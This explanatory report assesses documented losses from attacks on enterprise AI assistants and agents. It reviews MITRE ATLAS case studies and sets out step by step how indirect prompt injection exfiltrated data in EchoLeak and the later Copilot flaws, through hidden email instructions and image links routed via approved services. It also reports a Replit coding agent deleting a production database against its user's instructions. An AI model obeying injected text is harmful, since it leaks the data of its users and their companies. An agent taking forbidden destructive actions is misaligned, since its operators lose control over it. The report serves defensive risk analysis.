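# Losses from documented compromises of enterprise AI assistants and agents

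## What counts as a compromise, and what counts as a loss?

Enterprise AI assistants and agents are programs that use a large language model to work with a company's own mail, files and software. An assistant answers employees' requests from that data, for example by finding a contract or summarising a long email thread. An agent also takes actions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program whose language model chooses which tools to use and then acts on whatever they return. Coding agents read and write code and run commands on a developer's machine or build system, while other agents delete mail, fill in web forms or sign cryptocurrency transfers.

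Security researchers have published many ways to turn enterprise AI assistants and agents against the companies that run them, but far fewer reports show that a company lost anything. Writers tend to use "incident" for both the attack methods and the losses, so assessing the losses requires narrower terms.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, PowerPoint and other Office apps, is a typical assistant. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents in the company's account for material relevant to the user's request. It sends the request and that material to the model, then returns the model's answer. It retrieves only what the signed-in user has permission to open, so an intern's Copilot cannot retrieve board minutes that the intern cannot open.

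An agent adds a loop in which the model plans and decides at each turn whether to call a tool, and the tool's result goes back into the model's input for the next turn (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*). Connectors are software that links the agent to other services. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent call tools from other publishers. A connector often holds an access token, a digital key that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf.

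In a hypothetical case, a furniture wholesaler gives its sales staff an email assistant that can search the signed-in user's mailbox and shared drive and send mail in that user's name. A salesperson asks it to summarize the week's supplier mail. The mailbox includes a message from an outsider containing instructions for any AI system processing it to send the customer price list to an outside address. The salesperson never opens the message, but the assistant retrieves it because it looks like supplier mail from that week. The salesperson's permissions cover both the message and the price list.

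This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when, as here, the attacker has no direct access to the system and the text arrives in content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to eliminate. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by marking the form's contents as data when they pass them to the database. A language model has no such separation between data and commands. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text it is given, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer privileges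 can induce to misuse its own.

Defences reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists several that Google uses in its own office assistant, including asking the user to confirm an action and training the model to ignore commands hidden in data, but does not treat the problem as one that can be solved once. Recent measurements support this view. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs. A substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded, models rarely refused explicitly, and greater capability did not by itself make a model more robust.

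The harm a successful injection can do depends mostly on the tools the assistant can use. David C says the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the wholesaler, the worst case is that the attacker could mail anything a salesperson can read to anyone.

### Losses and hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers developed for systems such as aircraft and power plants, starts by identifying the outcomes to avoid. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write in the *STPA Handbook* that a loss "involves something of value to stakeholders"; it can be a death, a wrecked vehicle, a leak of sensitive information or anything else the stakeholders find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. Their example is a chemical plant that releases toxic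 gas. The plant's engineers can influence the release but not the wind, and if the wind carries the gas away from the town, the hazard has occurred without a loss.

For the wholesaler, a loss would be a competitor getting hold of its customers' prices. The matching hazard is that the assistant sends confidential data to an unapproved address. The wholesaler doesn't control whether that address belongs to a competitor or the message bounces.

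The handbook warns against listing as a hazard either a state the system needs to do its job or a cause. "Aircraft in flight" can lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard because aircraft have to fly. "The assistant reads mail from outside" fails as a hazard for the same reason. "The model followed an injected instruction" is a possible cause, like "brake failure". The same confidential file could also be disclosed because of a model error or a careless request, so leaving the cause out of the hazard helps the analysis include those possibilities.

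Security specialists also use the terms *threat* and *vulnerability*, either of which can exist for years without causing a loss. The most common definition of a threat in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through unauthorised access to information, its destruction, disclosure or modification, or denial of service. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The outsider's email is a threat to the wholesaler. The vulnerability is a model that cannot reliably distinguish the email from the salesperson's request, in a product that sends mail without requiring approval.

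There may also be no broken component to find afterwards. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that more and more losses come from interactions among components that each work as designed. At the wholesaler, the mail server delivered a message, the search found a relevant document, the permission check correctly passed it, and the mail tool sent what it received. An analyst who checked each component separately might find no fault in any of them.

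### Types of loss

To arrive at a list of losses, Leveson and Thomas have the stakeholders name what they value and then turn each value into its loss. Doshi and colleagues did this for a small calendar agent. Its user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information; the other people at a meeting value timely notice, so the loss is a late update. The same exercise for a company that runs assistants and agents gives a longer list:

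- Data disclosed: information reaches someone not entitled to it. Moving it out of the organisation to such a person is exfiltration.
- Credentials stolen: passwords, access tokens and other keys.
- Data or code altered or destroyed, whether that means a wiped database or a few malicious lines added to a program.
- Service interrupted, for the company's staff or its customers.
- Money taken, or run up in charges. A fraudulent transfer is the obvious case, but a thief who uses a company's account with a cloud provider leaves it with the bill.
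- Response and legal costs: investigators, replacement of keys, notices to customers, fines and settlements.
- Harm to third parties, such as customers whose details leak or another firm whose systems the attacker reaches next.

According to the handbook, analysts should also record what they leave out. This list excludes reputational damage. Such damage is a loss, but it is hard to observe apart from the lost customers and legal bills that follow from it, and including both would count the same damage twice.

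Stolen credentials are an unusual kind of loss, because most companies value a token only for the control it gives them over what it opens. Suppose an attacker copies the token that connects the wholesaler's assistant to the shared drive. The company has already lost something, since an outsider now holds a working token that somebody must find and revoke. The outsider's possession of the token is also a hazard in the STPA sense, because under unfavorable conditions it leads to disclosed data, deleted files or a demand for money. The attacker no longer needs the assistant to cause these harms. The theft of the token and any harm the attacker later does with it are therefore separate losses, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a report that an attacker took 500 tokens does not establish that the attacker read 500 companies' files.

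### Four levels of evidence

The wholesaler's price list could turn up in four quite different reports.

In the mildest cases, researchers set up a copy of the assistant with a mailbox full of dummy files, send it a message and receive a dummy price list. This is a demonstration, which shows what is possible without harming anyone. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Although the paper about it had "real-world exploit" in its title, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records of agent-related events, codes it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. The thousands of attack runs in *INFUSE* are also demonstrations.

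The next category is the attempt in the wild, in which a real criminal sends the message to the real wholesaler, but there is no evidence that the assistant acted on it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency draws the same line for its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active exploitation. SecurityWeek reports that failed attempts count for the catalogue, while scanning and proof-of-concept code do not. The broadest search for prompt injection attempts is from Google's security team, which published results in April 2026 from Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Most of the injected text the team found was pranks, search-ranking tricks or efforts to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages aimed to steal data, and others to delete the files on a reader's machine. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February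 2026, though the team thought the destructive example it examined was unlikely to work. The archive doesn't show whether any assistant followed the injected instructions.

A compromise is confirmed when an attacker has succeeded in changing or entering a real system. The third level covers confirmed compromises with no loss on record. For example, the wholesaler's logs might show that the assistant searched the shared drive on the outsider's instructions and prepared the message, but a mail filter stopped it. Or the message might have gone out, and the company has not disclosed what was attached. The first case is a near miss and the second may well be a serious leak, but people outside the company may be unable to tell them apart, so the lack of a recorded loss does not mean that no loss occurred.

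The fourth level, realized loss, requires documentation that a real party suffered a loss. This could be the wholesaler's notice to customers that their prices had leaked, or a regulator's finding that they had. Kumar and colleagues apply much the same test in their registry. Of 110 records of attacks or attempts in the wild, 92 involved realized harm and 18 did not, so an attack in the wild is not enough to establish a loss. Research can also cause real harm, as it did in five of 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. This can happen when someone runs a test on a live system that other people depend on.

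The third level needs a rule for response costs, which are on the list of losses. A response cost counts as realized when a source records it. Otherwise, the case's classification doesn't change. Every confirmed compromise probably does involve a realized loss, since any real intrusion takes somebody at least an afternoon of checking logs. But classifying every case that way would erase a useful distinction by assuming what each company did next.

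MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses its own labels, which do not exactly match these levels. The levels grade what a report establishes. An analyst can use them when ordering hazards, but they do not measure a hazard's severity.

### Criminals' tools and unprovoked failures

This report covers attacks on an assistant or agent that an organisation runs, or on the connectors and tokens around it. It excludes attacks in which criminals use their own agents as tools against others. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) describes one such case, which Spain's data protection agency announced in September 2026. An agent logged in to a system, searched it for vulnerabilities, and used them to modify personal data and reach invoices. The agency described the agent as "an instrument" for linking the phases of the attack. The harm to the victim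 may be just as great, but a company with no AI could have suffered it, so the case is of little use for understanding the hazards of running an assistant. For the same reason, the report excludes the "industrial-scale" use of AI models by attackers that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes.

A case still counts as a compromise when an attacker's instructions reach a company's own coding agent and the agent then steals the company's files. The line is less clear here because the agent is also the criminal's tool, but the company installed it and gave it its permissions, and its defences failed.

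This report uses no-attacker failures, in which an agent does harm without having been attacked, only as a comparison. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software founders, during a freeze on code changes. The user had told it many times to change nothing without permission, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. This was a realized loss without a compromise. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 62 had no attacker. They use "hazard" more narrowly than STPA does, to mean the feature of the agent's surroundings to which a report attributes the harm. In Replit's case that was a test suite that shared the live database, which Leveson and Thomas would probably classify as a cause.

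Some events are hard to classify from outside. Wang and colleagues also mention an OpenAI agent that got into health portals run by the Australian government. The government began an investigation in September 2026. To the people who run the portals, an outsider got into their system. If nobody steered the agent there, it is a no-attacker failure, and the party with reason to complain never deployed an agent.

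## What do the MITRE ATLAS case studies record?

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods and case studies that each follow one attack from start to finish. The July 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) has 68 case studies, 30 of which concern assistants, agents or the software around them. Researchers carried out the attacks in 28 of those 30. One of the other two caused no reported damage. In the other, a malicious attacker used a fake connector that copied its users' emails to whoever had published it.

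### How a case study is built

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Its top level consists of 16 tactics, which are goals an attacker has at some stage, such as initial access or exfiltration. Techniques are ways of achieving those goals. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique that usually appears under the Execution tactic.

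A case study consists of a written description, a few labelled fields and an ordered chain of steps. The fields give the actor, the target, the date and the type, which is either "Incident" or "Exercise". Each step links one technique to one tactic and explains in a sentence or two how the attacker used the technique. No field records losses, so analysts have to work out from the text what a victim lost, or whether there was a victim.

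CS0026 is a typical example. In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity got Microsoft 365 Copilot to give a user the wrong bank details for a supplier. MITRE breaks the attack into 14 steps. The researchers first found that Copilot indexes every email a user receives, whether or not the user opens it. They probed Copilot to learn how it separates documents and which search functions it can call. Then they wrote an email that Copilot was likely to retrieve when somebody asked for the supplier's account number, and hid the malicious part from the human reader. When the user asked, Copilot retrieved the email, ignored other documents and cited the email as if it were a reliable source.

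The fourteenth step, under the tactic Impact, is financial harm to the organisation, which would occur only if the user made the payment. MITRE describes no payment and lists the case study's type as "Exercise".

### "Realized" techniques

Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity grade, which shows how much evidence there is that anyone has used it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

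- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker) or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

A technique gets the last grade if at least one real attacker has used it somewhere. The definition doesn't require the attacker to have succeeded or anyone to have lost anything, so the grade doesn't mean "realized loss". For example, "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" has this grade, but it largely consists of finding and downloading models, datasets and software that are already public, which is preparation that costs the eventual victim nothing.

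Feasible and Demonstrated techniques both correspond to demonstrations, the lowest of the four levels of evidence. A Realized technique could rest on any of the other three. Even a failed attempt seems to be enough for a technique to count as Realized. In CS0043, which is typed as an "Incident", researchers at the security company Check Point found malware containing a prompt injection that was apparently meant to fool AI malware detectors. The injection didn't work on any model they tried.

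According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), the ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by maturity to prioritise emerging or mature threats. This is a sensible use of the maturity grade, since it matters which methods real attackers have used. But an analyst who entered the grade in a risk register as evidence of past losses would be overstating the record.

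### Counting the records

Of the 68 case studies, 50 are exercises and 18 are incidents. The catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025, and 24 of the 35 added since then concern assistants, agents or their connectors.

The count of thirty includes records in which the attacker subverted or broke into a product that uses a language model to answer requests or take actions. It also includes records of attacks that came through a connector, add-on, settings file or software framework made for such products. Consumer products are included because they work in much the same way as the enterprise versions and some of the attacks carry over directly. The count excludes services that only rent out access to a model.

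| Target | Records | Type | Loss reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace assistants and agents: Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI, a Copilot Studio agent, Atlassian's MCP connector, a test email assistant | CS0024, CS0026, CS0035, CS0037, CS0039, CS0059 | Exercise | None |
| General assistants: Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Bard, Gemini, and the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot | CS0020, CS0021, CS0029, CS0036, CS0038, CS0040, CS0063, CS0066 | Exercise | None |
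| Coding agents: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code's GitHub Action | CS0041, CS0045, CS0067 | Exercise | None |
| Agents that operate a computer: Claude, OpenClaw | CS0046, CS0050, CS0051, CS0055 | Exercise | None |
| Agent frameworks and a sample MCP tool | CS0052, CS0054, CS0062 | Exercise | None |
| MathGPT, a public website that answers maths questions | CS0016 | Exercise | A temporary outage |
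| Lenovo's customer service chatbot | CS0060 | Exercise | Session cookie data reached the researchers; no misuse |
| Exposed OpenClaw control panels | CS0048 | Exercise | A researcher saw strangers' credentials; no misuse |
| An add-on for OpenClaw | CS0049 | Exercise | None, though 16 users ran the researcher's code |
| Amazon Q coding extension | CS0047 | Incident | None to customers |
| Fake Postmark connector | CS0053 | Incident | Users' emails |

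Another analyst could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. MathGPT only just qualifies, since its one tool was a Python interpreter that ran whatever code the model wrote. Four of the excluded records are about equally close:

- CS0022, in which researchers published a harmless package under a name that ChatGPT had invented.
- CS0043, the malware with the failed prompt injection.
- CS0061, a demonstration in which malware used public AI assistants to relay messages.
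- CS0064, in which researchers hid instructions in downloadable model files.

Including all four would bring the total to 34 records and three incidents, and would add no documented loss.

The 16 incidents that don't meet the rule include a poisoned Twitter chatbot from 2016, malware that gets its next command from a language model, and campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude. Some involved heavy losses. Two people in China fooled the facial recognition on a local government's tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million. A man in the United States wore wigs to match his forged driving licences, got past an identity check and drew at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.

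MITRE gives sums of money when it has them, but they don't always measure losses. The largest dollar figure in the case studies, nearly $1 billion in CS0023, is an estimate of the value of compromised machines that ran a programming framework called Ray, not of money lost. Intruders had used some of the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

### Why Impact steps are a poor count of harm

The case studies have no field for losses, and counting their Impact steps is not a reliable substitute. The Impact tactic covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or to erode confidence in them. Many attack chains end with an Impact step that describes what the attack could lead to, whether or not it did.

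In the first 38 records, CS0000 to CS0037, 20 of the 27 exercises (74%) and 8 of the 11 incidents (73%) have at least one Impact step. An analyst can therefore infer almost nothing from the presence of an Impact step about whether the attack was real.

Nine of those 38 records concern assistants or agents, and seven of the nine have Impact steps. Most of these steps describe possible harm. CS0024 covers Morris II, a prompt injection built by researchers that copies itself from one email assistant to the next. Its Impact step is that users "may" have personal information leaked. CS0036, on stealing login tokens from the memory of desktop AI apps, has four Impact steps, all things the attacker "could" do. CS0059 is similar. It covers EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that an email could exploit without a click. MITRE notes that Microsoft has fixed the flaw and that there is no evidence of exploitation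 in the wild, so any customer's loss is hypothetical.

MathGPT is the exception among the seven. Its tester, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, caused a small but real interruption of service by getting the live website to run a calculation that never ended. The site stopped responding until the server restarted. The same chain has a second Impact step, running up charges on the site's OpenAI account. Stumpp had obtained the key needed to do this, but MITRE says only that it "could have" happened.

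Incidents have the same problem. In CS0032, phishing pages with altered company logos got past one model in a commercial detector, but the detector's other components flagged them. The chain of steps still goes on to list harms that "may" befall a user whose credentials are stolen. CS0034 is more misleading. It concerns ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals for fooling identity checks. In the last step, MITRE writes in the past tense that the bad actor caused financial harm to the victim. An automated tally of the steps would therefore record a loss, but MITRE introduces the chain as an account of how someone could use the tool and identifies no victim.

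The count also misses real losses. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's pre-release version on Linux got the malicious package, which collected files and login keys from their machines and sent them out. The record of this attack, CS0015, has no Impact step because ATLAS classifies data theft as Exfiltration.

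Adding the Exfiltration steps to the count wouldn't make it a much better measure of losses. In CS0037, an agent that answers customers' emails retrieves every record in "the victim's" customer database and sends the results to an outsider. According to the description, Zenity's researchers had built the agent, modelling it on one that the consultancy McKinsey uses, so no company lost its customer list.

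### Records that strain the labels

A case study's type field is a better guide than its steps to what happened to the people targeted. But the field mostly reflects who carried out the attack and why, so it can still be a poor guide.

CS0047 is an incident, because an outsider got destructive instructions for an agent into a published release of Amazon's coding extension. A syntax error stopped the instructions from running, and no customer was affected. CS0049, by contrast, is an exercise involving OpenClaw (then called ClawdBot), a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices and extend with add-ons called skills. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill in a public registry. It contained a prompt injection that made the assistant run a command and contact O'Reilly's server. In the first eight hours, 16 users downloaded and ran the skill.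 O'Reilly used the access only to warn them, but could have taken over their machines.

The exercise ran an attacker's code on more outsiders' machines than the incident record reports. Both cases are confirmed compromises with no loss on record, the third of the four levels of evidence. The label separates them by O'Reilly's good intentions, which is a reasonable way to sort attackers. For assessing the hazard of unvetted add-ons, though, the 16 users are strong evidence that people will install one and that the assistant will follow its instructions. The fake Postmark connector also spread through a public registry, but its publisher did more than warn users.

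ATLAS doesn't always label well-intentioned research an "Exercise", either. A day before the poisoned skill appeared, O'Reilly had found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, some with no login. Their settings included strangers' keys for Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. ATLAS classifies this case, CS0048, as an "Exercise". In 2020 researchers at spiderSilk found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, which makes facial recognition software. The repository contained working credentials and keys to stored video. ATLAS classifies that case, CS0006, as an "Incident". In both cases, researchers found secrets in someone else's misconfigured system. On a strict reading both are small losses, because information reached someone who wasn't entitled to it.

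Three more incidents involve AI services without any compromise of an assistant or agent:

- In CS0030 criminals broke into systems through a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites. They found cloud credentials there and set up a way to resell access to the language models that the victims were paying for. The daily cost in the record is a worst-case estimate by the security company Sysdig.
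- In CS0042 spies who had been inside a network for months used one of OpenAI's interfaces to pass commands to their malware and collect the results.
- In CS0057 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 gathered customer credentials that were exposed in public sources. It used them to get into AI services and sold tools for producing illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities.

These were real attacks, and the first and third used paying customers' credentials. But all three could have happened to companies with no assistants or agents, so they belong in an assessment of cloud accounts and network security. Counting them as compromised agents would raise the number of incidents from two to five.

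Loose wording, some of it MITRE's, can make exercises sound like real incidents. MITRE describes the MathGPT case as an "incident" but lists its type as "Exercise". Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, announced an analysis of "OpenClaw incidents" three days after four OpenClaw case studies entered the data file, and all four are exercises. Outside MITRE, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites the Copilot bank-details attack and the Morris II worm as "real-world case studies". The first was a red-team exercise on a real product, and the second ran against a target that the researchers had set up.

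The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm from AI, uses "incident" differently. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. An event can therefore be an incident there and an exercise in ATLAS. In CS0022, for example, researchers uploaded an empty version of an invented software package to see who would download it, and counted more than 30,000 downloads. The AI Incident Database lists this exercise as Incident 731. Adding up incidents from the two catalogues would mix two definitions and count some events twice.

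### Why ATLAS includes demonstrations

ATLAS would be less useful if MITRE removed the exercises. Its purpose is to help defenders prepare for attacks, so whether a method works matters much more than who used it first. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on playbooks that let a company rehearse attacks on its own systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) similarly argues for drawing on both real attacks and red-team demonstrations, so that testers can imitate known threats instead of inventing them.

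Researchers can also describe every step they took, which a victim reconstructing an intrusion from logs often can't. These details show where a safeguard might work and where one has already failed. In CS0045, a web page gets the coding agent Cursor to attempt a command that would send out stored credentials, but Cursor asks the user before running it. In CS0066, researchers at the security company Radware got data out of ChatGPT despite a control OpenAI had added to prevent such leaks. A company choosing safeguards for a similar assistant would want to know both facts before it suffers a loss.

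A common complaint about ATLAS is that it includes too few hypothetical attacks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for relying on documented attacks without adding forward-looking scenarios, and for gaps in its coverage of systems that coordinate several agents. The shortage of hypothetical attacks may be a problem for a company planning defences, but ATLAS contains too many of them for an analyst counting losses. Kumar and colleagues, whose own registry collects events, class ATLAS as a work that organises techniques, and it is better used that way. In hazard analysis, it can help explain how a hazard such as "the assistant sends confidential data to an unapproved address" might come about, but it can't show how often that has happened.

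MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, is closer to real events because it tracks known attacker groups and their campaigns. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for the October ATT&CK release lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the new campaigns, but the AI in that breach was the attackers' own tool.

ATLAS also omits some real attacks. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) compared it with reports in the AI Incident Database and, after removing duplicates, found 12 real-world attacks on or using machine learning that ATLAS lacked. One was Tek Fog, an app reportedly used in India to hijack trending topics and spread propaganda. The two incidents involving agents or connectors are therefore only those MITRE had chosen to write up by July 2026, and the true number is higher.

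## Has company data been stolen by manipulating an assistant?

Researchers have shown several times that an outsider can make an enterprise assistant leak its user's data. Their accounts and the large scans of the public web for prompt injection don't identify any company that lost data to a criminal this way. Criminals have stolen company data through connectors and stolen access tokens, but those thefts didn't require manipulating a model.

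Some flaws would make a theft harder to notice than others, and for those flaws the lack of a known victim is weaker evidence that no data was stolen.

### How EchoLeak worked

The best-documented demonstration is EchoLeak, the zero-click Copilot flaw that researchers at the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025. Its number in the public list of vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from published material, without having repeated it:

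1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like ordinary business correspondence, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions doesn't flag it.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material relevant to the question.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes the most sensitive details it has retrieved into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but the filter misses a less common way of writing them.
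4. When the answer appears on the employee's screen, the app tries to load the image automatically.
5. The app blocks images from unapproved sites, so the address leads to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list. That service fetches the attacker's address, and the company's data arrives in the attacker's server log.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer. At most, an employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

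"Zero-click" means that the attack works without the employee opening the email or following a link. The employee still has to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the message. The attacker doesn't choose the question, so each theft would be limited to whatever Copilot had gathered to answer it. At the furniture wholesaler, a question about supplier prices might expose the price list, but an unrelated question probably wouldn't.

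The same basic weakness had already appeared in other products. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks on a dozen products. These attacks are possible when an assistant has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Most companies buy an assistant to work with their private data, and one that reads email can hardly avoid text from strangers, so the way out is the easiest of the three to close. Reddy and Gujral also expect that strictly limiting which sites the app can contact would stop the leak, though they tested none of their proposed defences. Microsoft already limited the sites in this way, but one of the approved services would fetch an address the attacker chose.

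Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. It published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Security released the details. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do and how easily, regardless of whether anyone has tried one.

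Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production AI system. They also credit the private report and early fix with preventing harm. Both statements can be true if data was exfiltrated only in the researchers' own tests, as the public record suggests.

### Later Copilot flaws and other assistants

A year after EchoLeak, researchers got data out of the enterprise version of Copilot in much the same way. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, a company that sells data security products, describes a flaw in the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sends an employee a link to Microsoft's own site, with a request for Copilot written into the address. When the employee clicks the link, Copilot carries out the request as if the employee had typed it. In Varonis's test, Copilot searched the mailbox and put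 the title of an email into an image address.

Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it acted only once the answer was complete, and the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The request then went through Bing's image search, an approved Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses. EchoLeak had used Teams in the same way, and Microsoft had closed that route without removing every other service that could do this.

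An attacker could have reached anything the employee could open, including emails, meeting notes, salary files and the one-time codes that protect other accounts. Varonis describes only its own test and names no victim. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web, and had fixed it by the time Varonis published on 15 June. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked the flaw critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

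Two other attacks by Varonis worked on Copilot Personal, the consumer product. In Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), one click on a Microsoft link again started a request that the user hadn't written. Copilot's safeguard against leaks covered only its first attempt to contact an outside site, so the researchers had Copilot do everything twice. The attacker's server could then send further instructions based on each answer, even after the user had closed the chat. The researchers designed these instructions to collect information including the user's location and a summary of the last conversation. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

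Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2026. Exploiting it also took one click, and gave access to any Gmail, Google Drive, calendar or OneDrive account the user had connected. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. United Nations University notes that the attack did not affect the enterprise product, although Varonis writes of data leaving "enterprises". A company's data would be at risk only if an employee had connected a work account to consumer Copilot, as some employees do.

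MITRE's catalogue includes an exercise on Slack AI similar to those on ChatGPT and a Copilot Studio agent. Researchers posted instructions for the assistant in a public channel. When a user asked about a key stored in a private channel, the assistant put the key into a link that would send it to the attacker if the user clicked.

| Demonstration | What an attacker could reach | What is on record about victims |
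|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mail and files that Copilot retrieved for the user | Microsoft reported no exploitation |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Mail, calendar and company files open to the user | Varonis names none |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Personal details, past conversations, recently used files | Varonis names none |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Connected mail, files and calendars; Copilot's memory | Microsoft and Varonis reported no evidence of exploitation |
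| Slack AI | Secrets in the user's private channels | MITRE reports none |
| Copilot Studio agent | Every record in a customer database | None; the agent was Zenity's own |
| ChatGPT | Data available to the user's ChatGPT | MITRE reports none |

### What "no evidence of exploitation" supports

Published accounts give at least three versions of Microsoft's position on EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft had no evidence of exploitation in the wild. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure said nobody had exploited the flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* goes furthest, reporting that Microsoft "states that bad actors did not access sensitive user data" and saying in its headline that there was no data breach.

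The reliability of a "no evidence" statement depends on how thorough the search was. "Did not access" is a different claim because it covers every customer for as long as the flaw existed, and Microsoft could be sure of it only if it had complete records and had checked them.

A Microsoft advisory may contain very little about whether a flaw was exploited. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns a different flaw in Copilot's business chat, answers that question with "Exploited:No". It doesn't explain which records Microsoft searched or how far back they went. The answer is still fairly believable because a Microsoft employee found the flaw and nobody had disclosed it publicly, though an outsider could have found it independently.

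How much a search can find depends on the traces an attack leaves. With EchoLeak, the stolen data had to pass through Microsoft's Teams service in a request to fetch an image from an outside site, and SearchLeak needed a similar request to Bing. If Microsoft kept records of these requests, it could have searched them for the pattern once it knew the method. A customer would have had a much harder time. Its network would have shown an employee's browser contacting Microsoft, which is normal, and the answer on the screen wouldn't have mentioned the email that caused the leak.

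Reprompt would have been harder to investigate because its later instructions came from the attacker's server. An investigator who found the original link could tell that an attack had started, but not what data it had taken.

CoSnitch might have left almost no trace. The attack sent data out as part of a web address, using Copilot's ordinary ability to fetch web pages for summaries. According to Varonis, the request looks the same on the network as any other page that Copilot fetches. The attack could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory that survive a password change and, Varonis writes, leave no log entry that security tools would flag. Varonis reports seeing no evidence of exploitation, but if a theft looks just like normal use, an observer would expect to see none whether or not one had occurred.

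Varonis has a commercial reason to describe data theft as hard to detect. United Nations University reports that Microsoft also found no evidence of use before the fix. This is stronger evidence than the same statement from Varonis, because Microsoft holds records that Varonis doesn't and may have been able to rule out more. How much stronger depends on what Microsoft checked.

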